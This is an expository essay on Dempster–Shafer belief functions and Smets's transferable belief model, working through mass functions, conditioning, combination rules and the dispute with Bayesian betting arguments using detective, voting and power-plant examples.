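# The transferable belief model and the open-world and closed-world readings of belief functions

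## What is a belief function, and what is the transferable belief model?

A belief function is a mathematical object that records how strongly someone believes things when the evidence is incomplete. Most theories of rational belief use probability for this. Unlike probabilities, belief functions let a person commit belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Suppose a detective has good grounds for thinking that a killer is a man, but no grounds for suspecting one man more than another. With a belief function, the detective can believe "a man did it" to degree 0.7 while believing in the guilt of each particular man to degree 0. Probability doesn't allow this, because the probability that one of several people did it is the sum of their separate probabilities.

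The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a theory of evidence on it in the 1970s, now usually called Dempster–Shafer theory. The transferable belief model is the version that Philippe Smets, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, developed in papers from the late 1970s to 2005. Smets treated belief functions as a direct description of an agent's beliefs, with no underlying probabilities, and introduced a probability only when the agent has to choose an action.

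### Dividing one unit of belief

A belief function starts from a question and a finite list of possible answers that exclude one another. Shafer called this list a frame of discernment, or frame, and it is usually written Ω. If a murder has three suspects, Phil, Tom and Ann, and one of them did it alone, the frame is Ω = {Phil, Tom, Ann}.

A frame has to be fine enough to distinguish the possibilities the evidence bears on. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) gives the example of a burglary that looks like an inside job, for which Sherlock Holmes needs a frame that separates insiders from outsiders. Beyond that, how finely to divide the frame is largely a matter of convention, as Pichon (2025) points out in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, because one can always split an answer into several, such as "Tom" into "Tom with a key" and "Tom without a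 key".

Over the frame the detective spreads one unit of belief. The mass function m records the division. It gives every subset A of Ω a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to one:

$$\sum_{A \subseteq \Omega} m(A) = 1$$

A set Ω of three suspects has eight subsets, including the empty set ∅ and Ω itself. A probability distribution would divide a total of 1 among the three suspects, whereas a mass function m may divide it among any of the eight subsets. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) describes m(A) as the part of someone's belief that supports the claim that the true answer is in A but, for lack of information, supports nothing more specific.

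Smets illustrates this with a witness in a murder case, and the example needs only a third suspect to fit the frame above. A neighbour testifies that the killer is a man. The detective judges the neighbour reliable to degree 0.7. If the neighbour is reliable, the killer is Phil or Tom, and the testimony is silent on which. If the neighbour is unreliable (lying, say, or thinking of a man who left the house an hour earlier), the testimony has no bearing on the question and the killer could be any of the three. The detective's mass function is therefore

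m({Phil, Tom}) = 0.7, m(Ω) = 0.3,

with 0 on every other subset.

The 0.3 is not belief in Ann's guilt. An unreliable neighbour's word carries no information, so their saying that the killer is a man is no evidence that the killer is a woman. If the detective instead thought the neighbour knew the truth and was stating its opposite, the 0.3 would go to {Ann}. Smets has a separate operation for that case, which moves each mass to the complement of its set.

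Leaving the 0.3 on the whole frame follows what Smets calls the principle of minimal commitment, which is never to give a subset more support than the evidence justifies. Suppose we know only that an adviser, considering three answers a, b and c, believes {a} to degree 0.3 and {b, c} to degree 0.5. To adopt the adviser's beliefs, we put 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b, c}, and the remaining 0.2 on {a, b, c}, where it favours none of the answers. Some sets of constraints have no unique least committed solution, and Smets admits that extra requirements are needed in those cases.

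A probabilist would combine the same neighbour's evidence with a prior. Smets first sets up the problem with two answers, man and woman, and a prior probability of one half for each. The probability that the killer is a man is then 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. With three equally likely suspects, two of them men, the same sum gives 0.7 + (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.9. The neighbour's evidence is the same in both sums, and the prior supplies everything above 0.7. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified part of the probability and the remainder a random part, which would matter only if someone had drawn the killer by lot from a population with known proportions of men and women. A subjective Bayesian will not accept that description, because on the Bayesian view a prior of one half expresses an opinion and does not require a lottery. But both can agree on where the numbers come from, and the mass function keeps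 the neighbour's contribution separate from the rest.

### Belief and plausibility

The mass on {Phil, Tom} is not yet the detective's whole belief that the killer is in that set, because any mass on {Phil} alone or {Tom} alone would support the same claim. The degree of belief in A therefore adds up the masses on all the non-empty subsets of A:

$$bel(A) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq B \subseteq A} m(B)$$

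Smets leaves out the empty set because it is a subset of A and equally a subset of A's complement, so mass there supports neither against the other. The companion quantity, plausibility, adds up the masses on all the sets that overlap A:

$$pl(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

Plausibility is the most support that A could come to have if further information moved every movable portion its way. The two are tied together by the equation pl(A) = bel(Ω) − bel(not A). After the neighbour's testimony the detective's figures are these:

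| Set | bel | pl |
|---|---|---|
| {Phil} | 0 | 1 |
| {Tom} | 0 | 1 |
| {Ann} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {Phil, Tom} | 0.7 | 1 |
| {Phil, Ann} | 0 | 1 |
| {Tom, Ann} | 0 | 1 |
| Ω | 1 | 1 |

The beliefs in the first two rows cannot come from a probability distribution. A distribution that gives the pair {Phil, Tom} 0.7 must give at least one of the men 0.35 or more, but the detective gives each man a belief of zero and the pair 0.7. A belief of zero in Phil's guilt is compatible with a plausibility of one, so zero here means that there is no evidence specifically against him. A person who was sure of Phil's innocence would also give him a plausibility of zero.

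Belief functions obey an inequality where probabilities obey an equation. For any two sets,

$$bel(A \cup B) \geq bel(A) + bel(B) - bel(A \cap B),$$

and similar inequalities hold for three sets, four sets and so on. In the murder case the left side for {Phil} and {Tom} is 0.7 and the right side is 0. One consequence is that belief in a claim and belief in its denial need not add up to one: the detective believes "a man" to degree 0.7 and "a woman" to degree 0, and the missing 0.3 is uncommitted.

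Belief functions include ordinary probabilities and sets as special cases. If all the mass is on single answers, the inequalities become equations and bel is an ordinary probability. If all the mass is on one set, the mass function is equivalent to the statement that the answer is in that set, and the calculus reduces to reasoning with sets. In every case, m and bel represent the same state of opinion, since the masses can be recovered from the beliefs by subtraction. For a pair, the formula is m({Phil, Tom}) = bel({Phil, Tom}) − bel({Phil}) − bel({Tom}), which here gives 0.7 − 0 − 0 = 0.7.

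We can suppose the detective had no evidence before the neighbour came forward. The mass function for that state assigns a mass of 1 to Ω. Its belief function, called the vacuous belief function, gives every set other than Ω a belief of 0 and every non-empty set a plausibility of 1. Smets counts the ability to represent total ignorance among the model's main advantages over probability, and he supports this representation with a short argument. Someone writes three propositions on slips of paper labelled A, B and C, and tells you that exactly one is true. You have not read them, so by symmetry you should believe each to the same degree α. Smets holds that you also have no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, so your belief in "A or B" is α as well. But the inequality above makes that belief at least 2α, and a number α between 0 and 1 can satisfy α ≥ 2α only if it is 0.

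No probability meets both conditions, since symmetry gives each slip a probability of 1/3 and "A or B" a probability of 2/3. This counts against probability only if one accepts the second condition. A Bayesian can reject it on the grounds that "A or B" covers two slips and C covers one, which is a reason to expect "A or B" more. The argument shows that anyone who doesn't regard the number of slips as evidence must use the vacuous belief function, but it doesn't show that everyone must take that view.

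### Moving the masses

Now the police find security camera footage of Phil in another city at the time of the murder. The detective has to rule him out, which raises the question of what happens to the belief assigned to groups of suspects that include him.

The 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} represented the possibility that the neighbour is reliable, so the culprit was one of the men. Once Phil is ruled out, the same testimony supports Tom, and the whole 0.7 moves to {Tom}. The 0.3 on Ω represented the possibility that the neighbour's word is worthless, so the culprit could be anyone, and it moves to {Tom, Ann}. The detective now believes in Tom's guilt to degree 0.7, with a plausibility of 1. Belief in Ann's guilt is still 0 and its plausibility still 0.3. Smets named the model after this operation, in which mass stays on a set until new information transfers it to a smaller one.

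In general, when one learns that the true answer is not outside A, each mass m(C) goes to the part of C that lies inside A. The new mass on a set B within A is the sum of everything that arrives there:

$$m_A(B) = \sum_{C \,:\, C \cap A = B} m(C)$$

This transfer is called conditioning, and it is the belief-function counterpart of computing a conditional probability. It also follows the policy of minimal commitment. Masses could move to subsets in other ways, for instance by sending the 0.3 to {Ann} alone, and several of these would leave Phil with no plausibility. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) reports that, of all the ways that do, the transfer rule gives the least committed result.

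The probabilist's figures behave differently. With equal priors for the three suspects, the neighbour's evidence left Phil and Tom at 0.45 each and Ann at 0.10. Removing Phil and rescaling the rest gives Tom 0.45/0.55, about 0.82, and Ann about 0.18, so the camera evidence from another city nearly doubles Ann's probability. Phil's guilt was more likely if the neighbour was reliable (one in two) than if the neighbour was unreliable (one in three). His innocence therefore counts slightly against the neighbour, whose probability of being reliable falls from 0.70 to 0.64. Under the transfer rule, that probability stays at 0.7.

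Which treatment is right was already disputed in 1990, when Smets reported an objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*. Levi argued that anyone who has probabilities for both the reliability of the source and the answers must explain why learning about the answers should not change the probability that the source is reliable. Smets accepts this objection for people who have both. The detective in his model has a degree of trust in the neighbour but no prior probabilities for the suspects, and without those priors the fall from 0.70 to 0.64 cannot be computed.

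A more tangible case comes from Smets (1991), in *About Updating*. A pollster asks all 100 voters in a small electorate which of five candidates, a to e, they will choose on Sunday. Some have narrowed their choice only to a set:

| Voters | Choosing on Monday among | Left once a and b are dead |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | a, b, c or d | c or d |
| 22 | d or e | d or e |
| 21 | b, c or d | c or d |
| 15 | a, b or c | c |
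| 8 | a or b | nobody |
| 5 | a alone | nobody |

Candidates a and b then die in a car accident. The 15 voters who were choosing among a, b and c now have to vote for c, so c's guaranteed share rises from 0 to 15 per cent. The 50 who had both c and d on their lists are left with those two. In the model, these changes are a transfer of masses. Thirteen voters have no candidate left. If voting is compulsory, as in Belgium, they hand in blank ballots, and the count shows 13 per cent blank. If they may stay at home, the pollster works out the shares among the 87 who vote, and c's guaranteed share becomes 15/87, or 17.2 per cent. Smets uses the two counts to illustrate two forms of conditioning, one that keeps the share left without a candidate on record and one that drops it and rescales the rest. Because the example counts voters, it shows only that the arithmetic describes something real, and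 leaves open whether beliefs should change in the same way.

Mass can also end up on the empty set in the detective example. If the camera had cleared both Phil and Tom, the 0.7 that supported "one of the men" would move to ∅, leaving only 0.3 on {Ann}. One can leave the 0.7 on ∅ or normalise, which means removing the mass on the empty set and scaling the rest up to a total of one. Normalising here would raise the 0.3 to 1 and make Ann's guilt certain.

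### Two witnesses

Before anyone has cleared Phil, the neighbour's evidence gives the detective a mass function with 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on Ω. A taxi driver then says that the killer is a woman. The detective judges the driver reliable to degree 0.6, which gives a second mass function with 0.6 on {Ann} and 0.4 on Ω.

To combine the two, the detective takes each portion of one mass function with each portion of the other, multiplies the numbers and intersects the sets. The product goes to the intersection, the set of answers that both portions leave open:

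| | Neighbour: {Phil, Tom}, 0.7 | Neighbour: Ω, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver: {Ann}, 0.6** | ∅, 0.42 | {Ann}, 0.18 |
| **Driver: Ω, 0.4** | {Phil, Tom}, 0.28 | Ω, 0.12 |

As a formula, with m₁ and m₂ for the two mass functions and m₁₂ for their combination,

$$m_{12}(A) = \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(C) \quad \text{for every } A \subseteq \Omega.$$

This is the conjunctive rule, which assigns 0.28 to {Phil, Tom}, 0.18 to {Ann}, 0.12 to Ω and 0.42 to the empty set. The 0.42 is the product of the two reliabilities. It covers the case where both witnesses are reliable, so the killer would have to be both a man and a woman.

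Dempster's rule adds normalisation. It discards whatever has fallen on the empty set and divides the other masses by what is left:

$$m(A) = \frac{m_{12}(A)}{1 - m_{12}(\emptyset)} \quad \text{for } A \neq \emptyset, \qquad m(\emptyset) = 0.$$

Here the divisor is 0.58, which gives about 0.483 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.310 on {Ann} and 0.207 on Ω. The rule cannot be used if the sources contradict each other completely, because the divisor is then zero. Pichon explains the division with reasoning that goes back to Shafer. Since the two witnesses cannot both be reliable, the detective rules out that combination and rescales the probabilities of the others, as in ordinary conditioning.

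Normalisation keeps the proportions among the surviving masses but raises belief and plausibility. Under the conjunctive rule, the detective believes in Ann's guilt to degree 0.18, with a plausibility of 0.30. The neighbour's evidence alone gave the same plausibility, and the driver's evidence, which incriminates only Ann, did not raise it. Under Dempster's rule, the belief is 0.310 and the plausibility 0.517. The men's figures rise in the same proportion, with belief going from 0.28 to 0.483 and plausibility from 0.40 to 0.690.

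Conditioning is a special case of combination. The news that Phil is innocent corresponds to a mass function with all its mass on {Tom, Ann}, and combining it with the neighbour's evidence by the conjunctive rule gives the transfer described above. If a mass function puts mass only on single answers, it is a probability, and combining it by Dempster's rule with a source that puts all its mass on one set gives the usual conditional probability. Under either rule, the order of the witnesses makes no difference, and a source with all its mass on Ω changes nothing.

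Both rules multiply, which makes sense only for distinct bodies of evidence, whose uncertainties are unrelated. Suppose the taxi driver had said "a man" instead. The two witnesses would then leave only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 uncommitted, and belief in {Phil, Tom} would rise to 0.88. Now suppose the detective reads the neighbour's story in the newspaper and treats it as a second witness of reliability 0.7. The result is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 on the word of one person, and the mistake does not show in the calculation. Smets describes a less obvious version, in which two colleagues each report a combined opinion from two witnesses, and one witness spoke to both colleagues. Combining their reports counts that witness twice. Smets also concedes that "distinct" is an ill-defined concept, which is a real weakness because the theory's central operation depends on it.

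The rules also assume that the detective accepts both pieces of evidence, after allowing for doubt about each. Someone who accepts only that at least one of two sources is right needs the disjunctive rule, which takes the union of the sets where the conjunctive rule takes the intersection. For the neighbour and the driver, every union is the whole frame, so this rule would return the detective to total ignorance.

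### From Dempster to Smets

Shafer traces the rule for witnesses who agree to Bishop George Hooper, who in the seventeenth century, long before the theory existed, calculated how much credit to give to several people who testify to the same event. The modern theory begins with Dempster (1967), *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Dempster started with an ordinary probability on one set of circumstances and a mapping from each circumstance to a set of possible answers. In the neighbour example, the circumstances are "reliable", with probability 0.7, and "unreliable", with probability 0.3, and the mapping sends "reliable" to {Phil, Tom} and "unreliable" to Ω. Together, the probability and the mapping give every set of answers a lower and an upper probability, numerically the same as bel and pl. Dempster also supplied a rule for combining sources. His purpose was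 statistical inference, and in particular he was trying to make sense of R. A. Fisher's idea that data can yield probabilities for an unknown quantity without any prior.

Shafer met these papers as a graduate student and began studying them intensively in 1971. By his own account, he found the probability calculus convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He decided to reserve the word "probability" for chances and to build a separate theory of belief from Dempster's calculus. In his 1973 Princeton dissertation, he renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and gave axioms for them. He published *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976.

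Smets came to the subject from medicine. His 1978 thesis, written in French, presents a mathematical model of how a doctor reaches a diagnosis. According to *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, Smets's annotated list of his own work, the thesis contains the first statement of his generalisation of Bayes' theorem to belief functions. He set out the model at length in "Belief Functions", a chapter in a 1988 volume on non-standard logics. The chapter already included the example of a murder with uncertain witnesses, which Boivin (2019) works through in software in *The original peter, John and Mary example*, starting with a janitor who had been asleep. Most later writers cite "The transferable belief model" by Smets and Robert Kennes, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1994.

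Smets followed Shafer's 1976 book, in which beliefs need no underlying probability. He dropped Dempster's starting point, the probability on a set of circumstances, and for that reason called his model a "purified" form of the theory. He called the mass function a "basic belief assignment" to signal that no mapping from a probability lay behind it. He also disliked the label Dempster–Shafer because he thought it lumped together several models with the same formulas and different meanings, and he blamed it for much of the confusion in the literature. His own usage can add to the confusion. In his later papers "Dempster's rule" often means the rule without the normalising division, which most authors, including Pichon, call the conjunctive rule or the unnormalised Dempster's rule.

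### Two departures from common practice

In the usual theory of subjective probability, one function both represents a person's beliefs and guides their bets and actions. Smets separates these roles into two levels. At the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, I believe), the agent holds beliefs as belief functions, transfers masses when news arrives and combines sources. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a bet), the agent turns the belief function into a probability only when facing a decision, using a fixed formula that divides the masses among single answers, and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The detective deciding whether to arrest Tom tonight will use a probability of Tom's guilt that depends on both the belief function and the options open for betting. After the decision, the detective discards that probability and combines the next witness's evidence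 with the masses.

The other departure concerns the empty set. Shafer's book requires m(∅) = 0, and Dempster's rule enforces this by dividing the remaining masses by their total. Smets drops the requirement. After the neighbour and the driver have both testified, his detective may leave the mass of 0.42 on the empty set, in which case bel(Ω), his degree of belief that the killer is Phil, Tom or Ann, is only 0.58. Klawonn and Smets (1992), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, include this option in their definitions by saying that "at most one" element of the frame is the true answer, instead of the usual exactly one.

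Smets gave two explanations for mass on the empty set. It may measure conflict between the pieces of evidence, as it does when one witness reports a man and the other a woman. Or the frame may be incomplete, and the killer may be someone the detective has not thought of. *About Updating* shows how this second possibility affects the meaning of "it was not Phil". On the closed-world reading, which takes the true answer to be in the frame, the statement means that Tom or Ann did it, while on the open-world reading it means only that Phil did not.

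## Why does the model refuse to define belief by betting?

Smets separates holding a belief from acting on it because the best-known argument that beliefs must be probabilities is about bets. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave it its classic form in the 1920s and 1930s. If the argument works, a detective who believes "a man did it" to degree 0.7 and "a woman did it" to degree 0 is making a mistake, however well those numbers reflect the evidence.

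### Belief as a price

The betting argument starts from a definition of degree of belief as a price. In *Coherence*, Brian Skyrms explains de Finetti's definition with a contract that pays one pound of gold if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Your personal probability for the claim is the contract's value to you in pounds of gold, meaning the single price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell it.

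Suppose the detective uses the two degrees of belief above as prices. A bettor buys the contract on "a man" for 0.7 and gets the contract on "a woman" for nothing. One of the two must pay out, so the detective pays 1 and loses 0.3 whoever the killer is. A set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to more than 1, the bettor would sell both contracts to the detective instead, so the prices must add up to exactly 1 to avoid a Dutch book. Similar bets show that the price of "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, must equal the sum of their separate prices. Prices that avoid a Dutch book therefore obey the laws of probability, and if degrees of belief are prices, they must obey those laws too.

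The Dutch-book argument doesn't depend on actually meeting a bettor who knows all your prices, which few people ever do. As Christensen (1996) explains in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, its defenders treat the guaranteed loss as the symptom of an inconsistency. The contracts on "a man" and "a woman" together guarantee a payment of 1, yet the detective values the pair at 0.7. Ramsey accordingly saw the laws of probability as an extension of logic to partial belief. De Finetti also wanted a definition in terms of bets because he held that a quantity needs a procedure for measuring it. Without such a definition, he thought, talk of personal probability stays "at the level of verbal diarrhoea".

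### The step Smets rejects

In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1990), Smets agrees that the Bayesians have shown that coherent decisions require a probability function. He also agrees that beliefs guide decisions. But the Bayesian conclusion also assumes that the function an agent uses for choosing is the same one that represents the agent's opinions, and Smets rejects that premise. If beliefs guide choices through a calculation, only the output of the calculation has to obey the laws of probability.

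The detective can therefore keep 0.7 on "a man" and leave 0.3 uncommitted until somebody offers a bet on the killer's sex. The detective then splits the 0.3 equally and quotes prices of 0.85 and 0.15, which the bettor cannot exploit. Smets adds, citing a textbook on the philosophy of mind, that a belief can exist without showing in behaviour. For example, the detective may have a firm opinion about a century-old murder, even though nobody will ever act on that opinion.

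This blocks the Dutch book argument but gives no reason to prefer belief functions, since a Bayesian could accept both levels and use the same probabilities at each. Smets asks why anyone needs two levels if every decision is ultimately based on a probability, and answers that the two-level agent makes different decisions once new evidence arrives. If the bets are on the three suspects separately, the detective's betting probabilities after the neighbour's testimony are the same as the probabilist's. Once the camera clears Phil, the probabilist gives Tom about 0.82, while Smets's detective transfers the masses first and then computes a probability of 0.85 for Tom. The two-level detective would therefore buy a contract on Tom priced at 0.83, and the probabilist would decline it. Smets argues elsewhere that this way of updating doesn't expose the agent to a Dutch book over time.

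Smets also concedes part of de Finetti's point about measurement. He says that belief is not directly observable, and that a model of belief with no account of decisions would be useless because nobody could assess its numbers. But one can measure a thing by its effects without defining it as those effects. Christensen makes the same distinction. He says that people's preferences can be a reliable guide to their beliefs, even though defining things by their measurable effects has fallen out of favour, for temperature and length as well as for psychological states.

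A single bet reveals little about the beliefs of someone who follows Smets's model, because the price depends on which options are open for betting. The detective's probability for "a man" is 0.85 when the only bets are on the killer's sex and 0.90 when each suspect has a separate contract. Smets cites a result by Wilson (1993) that the probabilities produced by all possible lists of options are exactly those between bel and pl. An observer who saw the detective bet under enough different lists could therefore work out the underlying beliefs, so the credal level has observable consequences.

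### Two alarms in a power plant

Smets's main illustration concerns total ignorance. A guard in a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms come on. According to the instruction book, the first comes on when a circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second when a circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing about the circuits either, and so has a vacuous belief function for each, with a belief of 0 in C1 and in D1. For betting, dividing probability equally among each circuit's states gives C1 1/2 and D1 1/3. The guard then reads that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1.

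C1 and D1 are now two names for the same situation. Smets requires equivalent claims to receive equal belief, and C1 and D1 meet this requirement because both have belief 0. Their betting probabilities still differ because one comes from a list of two options and the other from a list of three. A Bayesian guard who had assigned 1/2 and 1/3 as beliefs would have to change at least one of them. Smets asks which one the guard should change, and why, given that the guard knows nothing about either circuit.

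A Bayesian can answer that the guard should have assigned probabilities to combinations of states from the start. If the guard initially treats the circuits as unrelated, the combination of C1 with D1 has probability 1/6, and the combinations of C2 with D2 or D3 have a total probability of 1/3. The new page rules out everything else, and rescaling gives C1 and D1 a probability of 1/3 each. This is coherent, but it depends on treating the circuits as unrelated, an opinion for which the guard had no evidence. Other starting opinions that also give C1 a probability of 1/2 and D1 a probability of 1/3 can lead to final probabilities for C1 and D1 anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

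The Bayesian can also object that Smets has only moved the difficulty to the pignistic level. After the guard reads the page, contracts on C1 and D1 pay out in the same circumstances, so a guard who bought the first for 1/2 and sold the second for 1/3 would lose 1/6 for certain. Smets avoids this by using one betting frame for each decision, which gives C1 and D1 the same probability whenever bets on both are available together. That probability is 1/2 if D2 and D3 always carry the same stake, and 1/3 if their stakes can differ.

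The guard's actions now depend on a distinction that may hardly matter. Suppose that C1 will cause damage of 100 unless the guard shuts the plant down, that a shutdown causes a loss of 40, and that the other states are harmless. D2 and D3 have the same consequences, so the guard considers only two options and gives C1 probability 1/2. The expected damage is 50, and the guard shuts the plant down. Now suppose that D3 would cause damage of 1. The guard has to distinguish D2 from D3, so the probability of C1 drops to 1/3 and the expected damage to about 34. A slight increase in danger has led the guard to leave the plant running.

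Smets's approach still has an advantage, because the arbitrary 1/2 or 1/3 affects only one decision. The guard then discards it and combines any later evidence with the original state of ignorance, whereas the Bayesian guard's opinion about how the circuits are related stays in every later calculation. But the example doesn't help the guard decide how much weight to give C1 tonight. Its equality of beliefs is also easy to get, since a vacuous belief function gives 0 to every claim that isn't certain.

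### Axioms in place of bets

If bets can't justify belief functions, something else has to. Smets (1997), in *The Normative Representation of Quantified Beliefs by Belief Functions*, admits that the proposal to use them had lacked a justification. His remedy was a set of axioms about how an ideal agent's beliefs should behave, none of which mentions betting. He had published a short version in *Quantifying Beliefs by Belief Functions* (1993) and put the full proofs in an unpublished report of 1995. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, count ten requirements in the 1997 version. The main conditions across Smets's papers are these:

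| Condition | What it requires | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The agent's evidence fixes one degree of belief for each claim | Subjective Bayesians, who let people with the same evidence differ |
| Comparability | Of any two claims, the agent believes one at least as strongly as the other | Anyone who represents opinion by a set of probabilities |
| Monotony and bounds | A claim gets no more belief than a claim it implies, and belief runs from a fixed minimum to a fixed maximum | Hardly anyone |
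| Equivalence | Claims that the evidence makes equivalent get equal belief | Hardly anyone |
| Refinement | Splitting an answer into finer ones, without relevant news, leaves belief in the old claims unchanged | Bayesians, when combined with the next condition |
| Conditioning | After the agent rules out some answers, beliefs must still respect equivalence and refinement | Bayesians |
| Closure | The agent can derive any state of belief from states of belief on less detailed frames | Anyone who sees no independent reason for it |

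Smets himself says that comparability is "not so innocuous", because it excludes theories such as that of the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Suppose you can say only that one claim has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and another has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. You have opinions about both claims, but you don't believe one more strongly than the other, or both equally strongly. Comparability rules out that state.

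The dispute with Bayesians is about refinement and conditioning, and Smets illustrates both with an example of broken equipment. Exactly one circuit has failed. Factory A makes good circuits and factory B makes poor ones, so you believe to degree 0.7 that the broken circuit came from B and to degree 0.3 that it came from A. You then learn that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink. Colour has nothing to do with failure, so you believe "green" to degree 0.3 and "white or pink" to degree 0.7. A sensor that detects only pink then reports that the broken circuit isn't pink. Smets thinks you should still believe to degree 0.3 that it came from A, because its colour doesn't affect your reasons for that number.

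A Bayesian who divided the 0.7 equally between white and pink would now raise the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. This reasoning is good, because a circuit from A was certain to pass the sensor's test and one from B might have failed it, so passing favours A. Smets objects, as he did over the killer's sex, that nobody drew the circuit at random. The Bayesian can again answer that an opinion is enough to justify a probability. Smets's equalities are reasonable only for someone who has no opinion about how likely pink was.

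Smets remarks that these equalities almost imply the mathematics of refinement and conditioning in the model, so a reader who grants them has granted most of what was in dispute. He generally defends his axioms by arguing that probability functions satisfy nearly all of them, so rejecting them might mean rejecting probability theory too. But he makes an exception for two properties that probability functions cannot satisfy together, and a Bayesian can give up one of these and keep everything else.

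The conditions up to conditioning don't single out belief functions, so Smets uses closure to finish the proof. In the 1993 paper, one solution for conditioning and refinement leads to belief functions and another to plausibility functions. The choice between them doesn't matter, because each function determines the other and the 1990 paper shows that both lead to the same betting probabilities.

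A belief function must also satisfy inequalities for three or more sets, which are harder to justify than the inequality for two. Suppose all the detective knows is that none of the three suspects is more likely than not to be guilty. The lowest probability compatible with this is 0 for each suspect, 0.5 for each pair and 1 for all three together. These numbers satisfy the inequality for every two sets but not the one for the three pairs together, which would require 1 to be at least 1.5. The corresponding masses are 0.5 on each pair and −0.5 on the whole frame. Smets returned to this problem in *Showing why measures of quantified beliefs are belief functions* (2003), where he constructed a case to show what goes wrong when a mass is negative. His argument assumes that a matrix multiplication can represent every revision of belief. But the detective's opinion is sensible, and someone who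 holds it might give up that assumption rather than the opinion.

### Probabilism without wagers

Christensen agrees with Smets that belief isn't a disposition to bet, and he argues for this more fully. The Dutch book argument is interesting only if people can have incoherent beliefs, such as being more confident of "P" than of "P or Q", so a belief can fail to produce the other beliefs that ought to go with it. Christensen sees no reason why it couldn't also fail to produce the preferences that ought to go with it, and if it can, having the preference isn't part of having the belief. He also imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If they thought "P" likelier than "P or Q", something would be wrong with their opinions, and it couldn't be an inconsistency in their preferences, because they have none.

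Yet Christensen keeps the conclusion that rational degrees of belief are probabilities. In his view, a degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer is inclined to bet. A belief of 2/3, for example, sanctions odds of 2 to 1. If someone can work out in advance how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, those odds are defective, and so are any beliefs that sanction all of them. This argument does not need the premise that Smets rejects, because the Dutch book counts as a criticism even if the detective would not bet at 0.7 and 0.

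Smets would have to deny that degrees of belief sanction odds directly. In his model, a belief of 0 in Phil's guilt doesn't make it fair to give away contracts on Phil, because 0 means only that no evidence points to Phil in particular. Only the pignistic probability sanctions odds. That reply is consistent, but it makes "degree of belief" mean something closer to "degree of support", and Smets also says that his model covers the same ground as subjective probability. Christensen's link between a person's confidence and fair odds is hard to resist, but I can't see why fair odds should be linked in the same way to how far the evidence supports a claim. Christensen himself says his argument offers intuitive support but is not a proof.

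Another defence of probability relies on accuracy instead of odds. Christensen credits James Joyce with the idea of measuring how accurate a set of degrees of belief is, and using that measure to support probability as a purely epistemic ideal. A standard measure is the squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. With 0.7 on "a man" and 0 on "a woman", the detective's error is 0.09 if the killer is a man and 1.49 if the killer is a woman. With 0.85 and 0.15, which are probabilities, the errors are 0.045 and 1.445, so they are closer to the truth in both cases.

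Separating belief from betting doesn't answer this objection, because the objection doesn't involve bets. A defender of the model can reply that the measure treats a belief of 0 as a confident denial, which is right for a Bayesian but not for Smets. A fair score would also have to account for plausibility, and it isn't obvious how.

### Bets that give belief functions

Other writers have defended belief functions with betting arguments like de Finetti's, but with different bets. In 1989 the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray did this by changing when a bet pays out. *Coherence in the aggregate* (2016) describes the rules. As in de Finetti's game, a bookmaker publishes a price for each claim and a gambler chooses the stakes. But the bets are settled using information that may leave some questions open, and a bet on a claim pays only if that information implies the claim. The prices are coherent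 if no choice of stakes guarantees the bookmaker a loss whatever the information turns out to be. Jaffray showed that the coherent prices are essentially the belief functions.

In this game the detective can safely charge 0.7 for a contract on "a man" and 0 for one on "a woman". A gambler who takes both contracts wins 0.3 if the information settles the killer's sex. If it reveals only that the killer is Phil or Ann, neither contract pays, and the detective keeps the 0.7. The price of a claim is now the value of a bet that the evidence will establish it, which fits the idea of belief as support well. But each mass then behaves like an ordinary probability that a certain piece of information will come to light. That is close to Dempster's starting point, which Smets had deliberately abandoned.

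Kerkvliet and Meester instead define the degree of belief in a claim as the most an agent would pay for a contract on it, and they let the agent demand a different price for selling one. The least the agent will accept for a contract on a claim is then 1 minus the belief in its denial. The detective would pay up to 0.7 for "a man" and sell for no less than 1, and would pay nothing for "a woman" and sell for no less than 0.3. A bettor would have to pay 1.3 for both contracts, so the Dutch book no longer works. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that the standard argument yields probabilities only because it assumes that buying and selling prices are equal.

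Kerkvliet and Meester start from three rules of coherence. The agent accepts any bet that is certain to win, judges bets by their relative size, and accepts two bets together if each is acceptable alone. They admit that the last two rules describe highly idealised agents, because anyone willing to risk one euro on a claim must also be willing to risk a million. The three rules prevent sure losses, but they allow many sets of prices that aren't belief functions. Kerkvliet and Meester therefore add a rule called B-consistency. If the agent became certain that the answer lay in a particular set, each bet would have a guaranteed payout, which is the least it could then pay. If one collection of bets has a total guaranteed payout at least as high as another's for every such set, the agent must be willing to pay at least as much for it in total. With this rule added, the buying prices for claims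 are exactly the belief functions.

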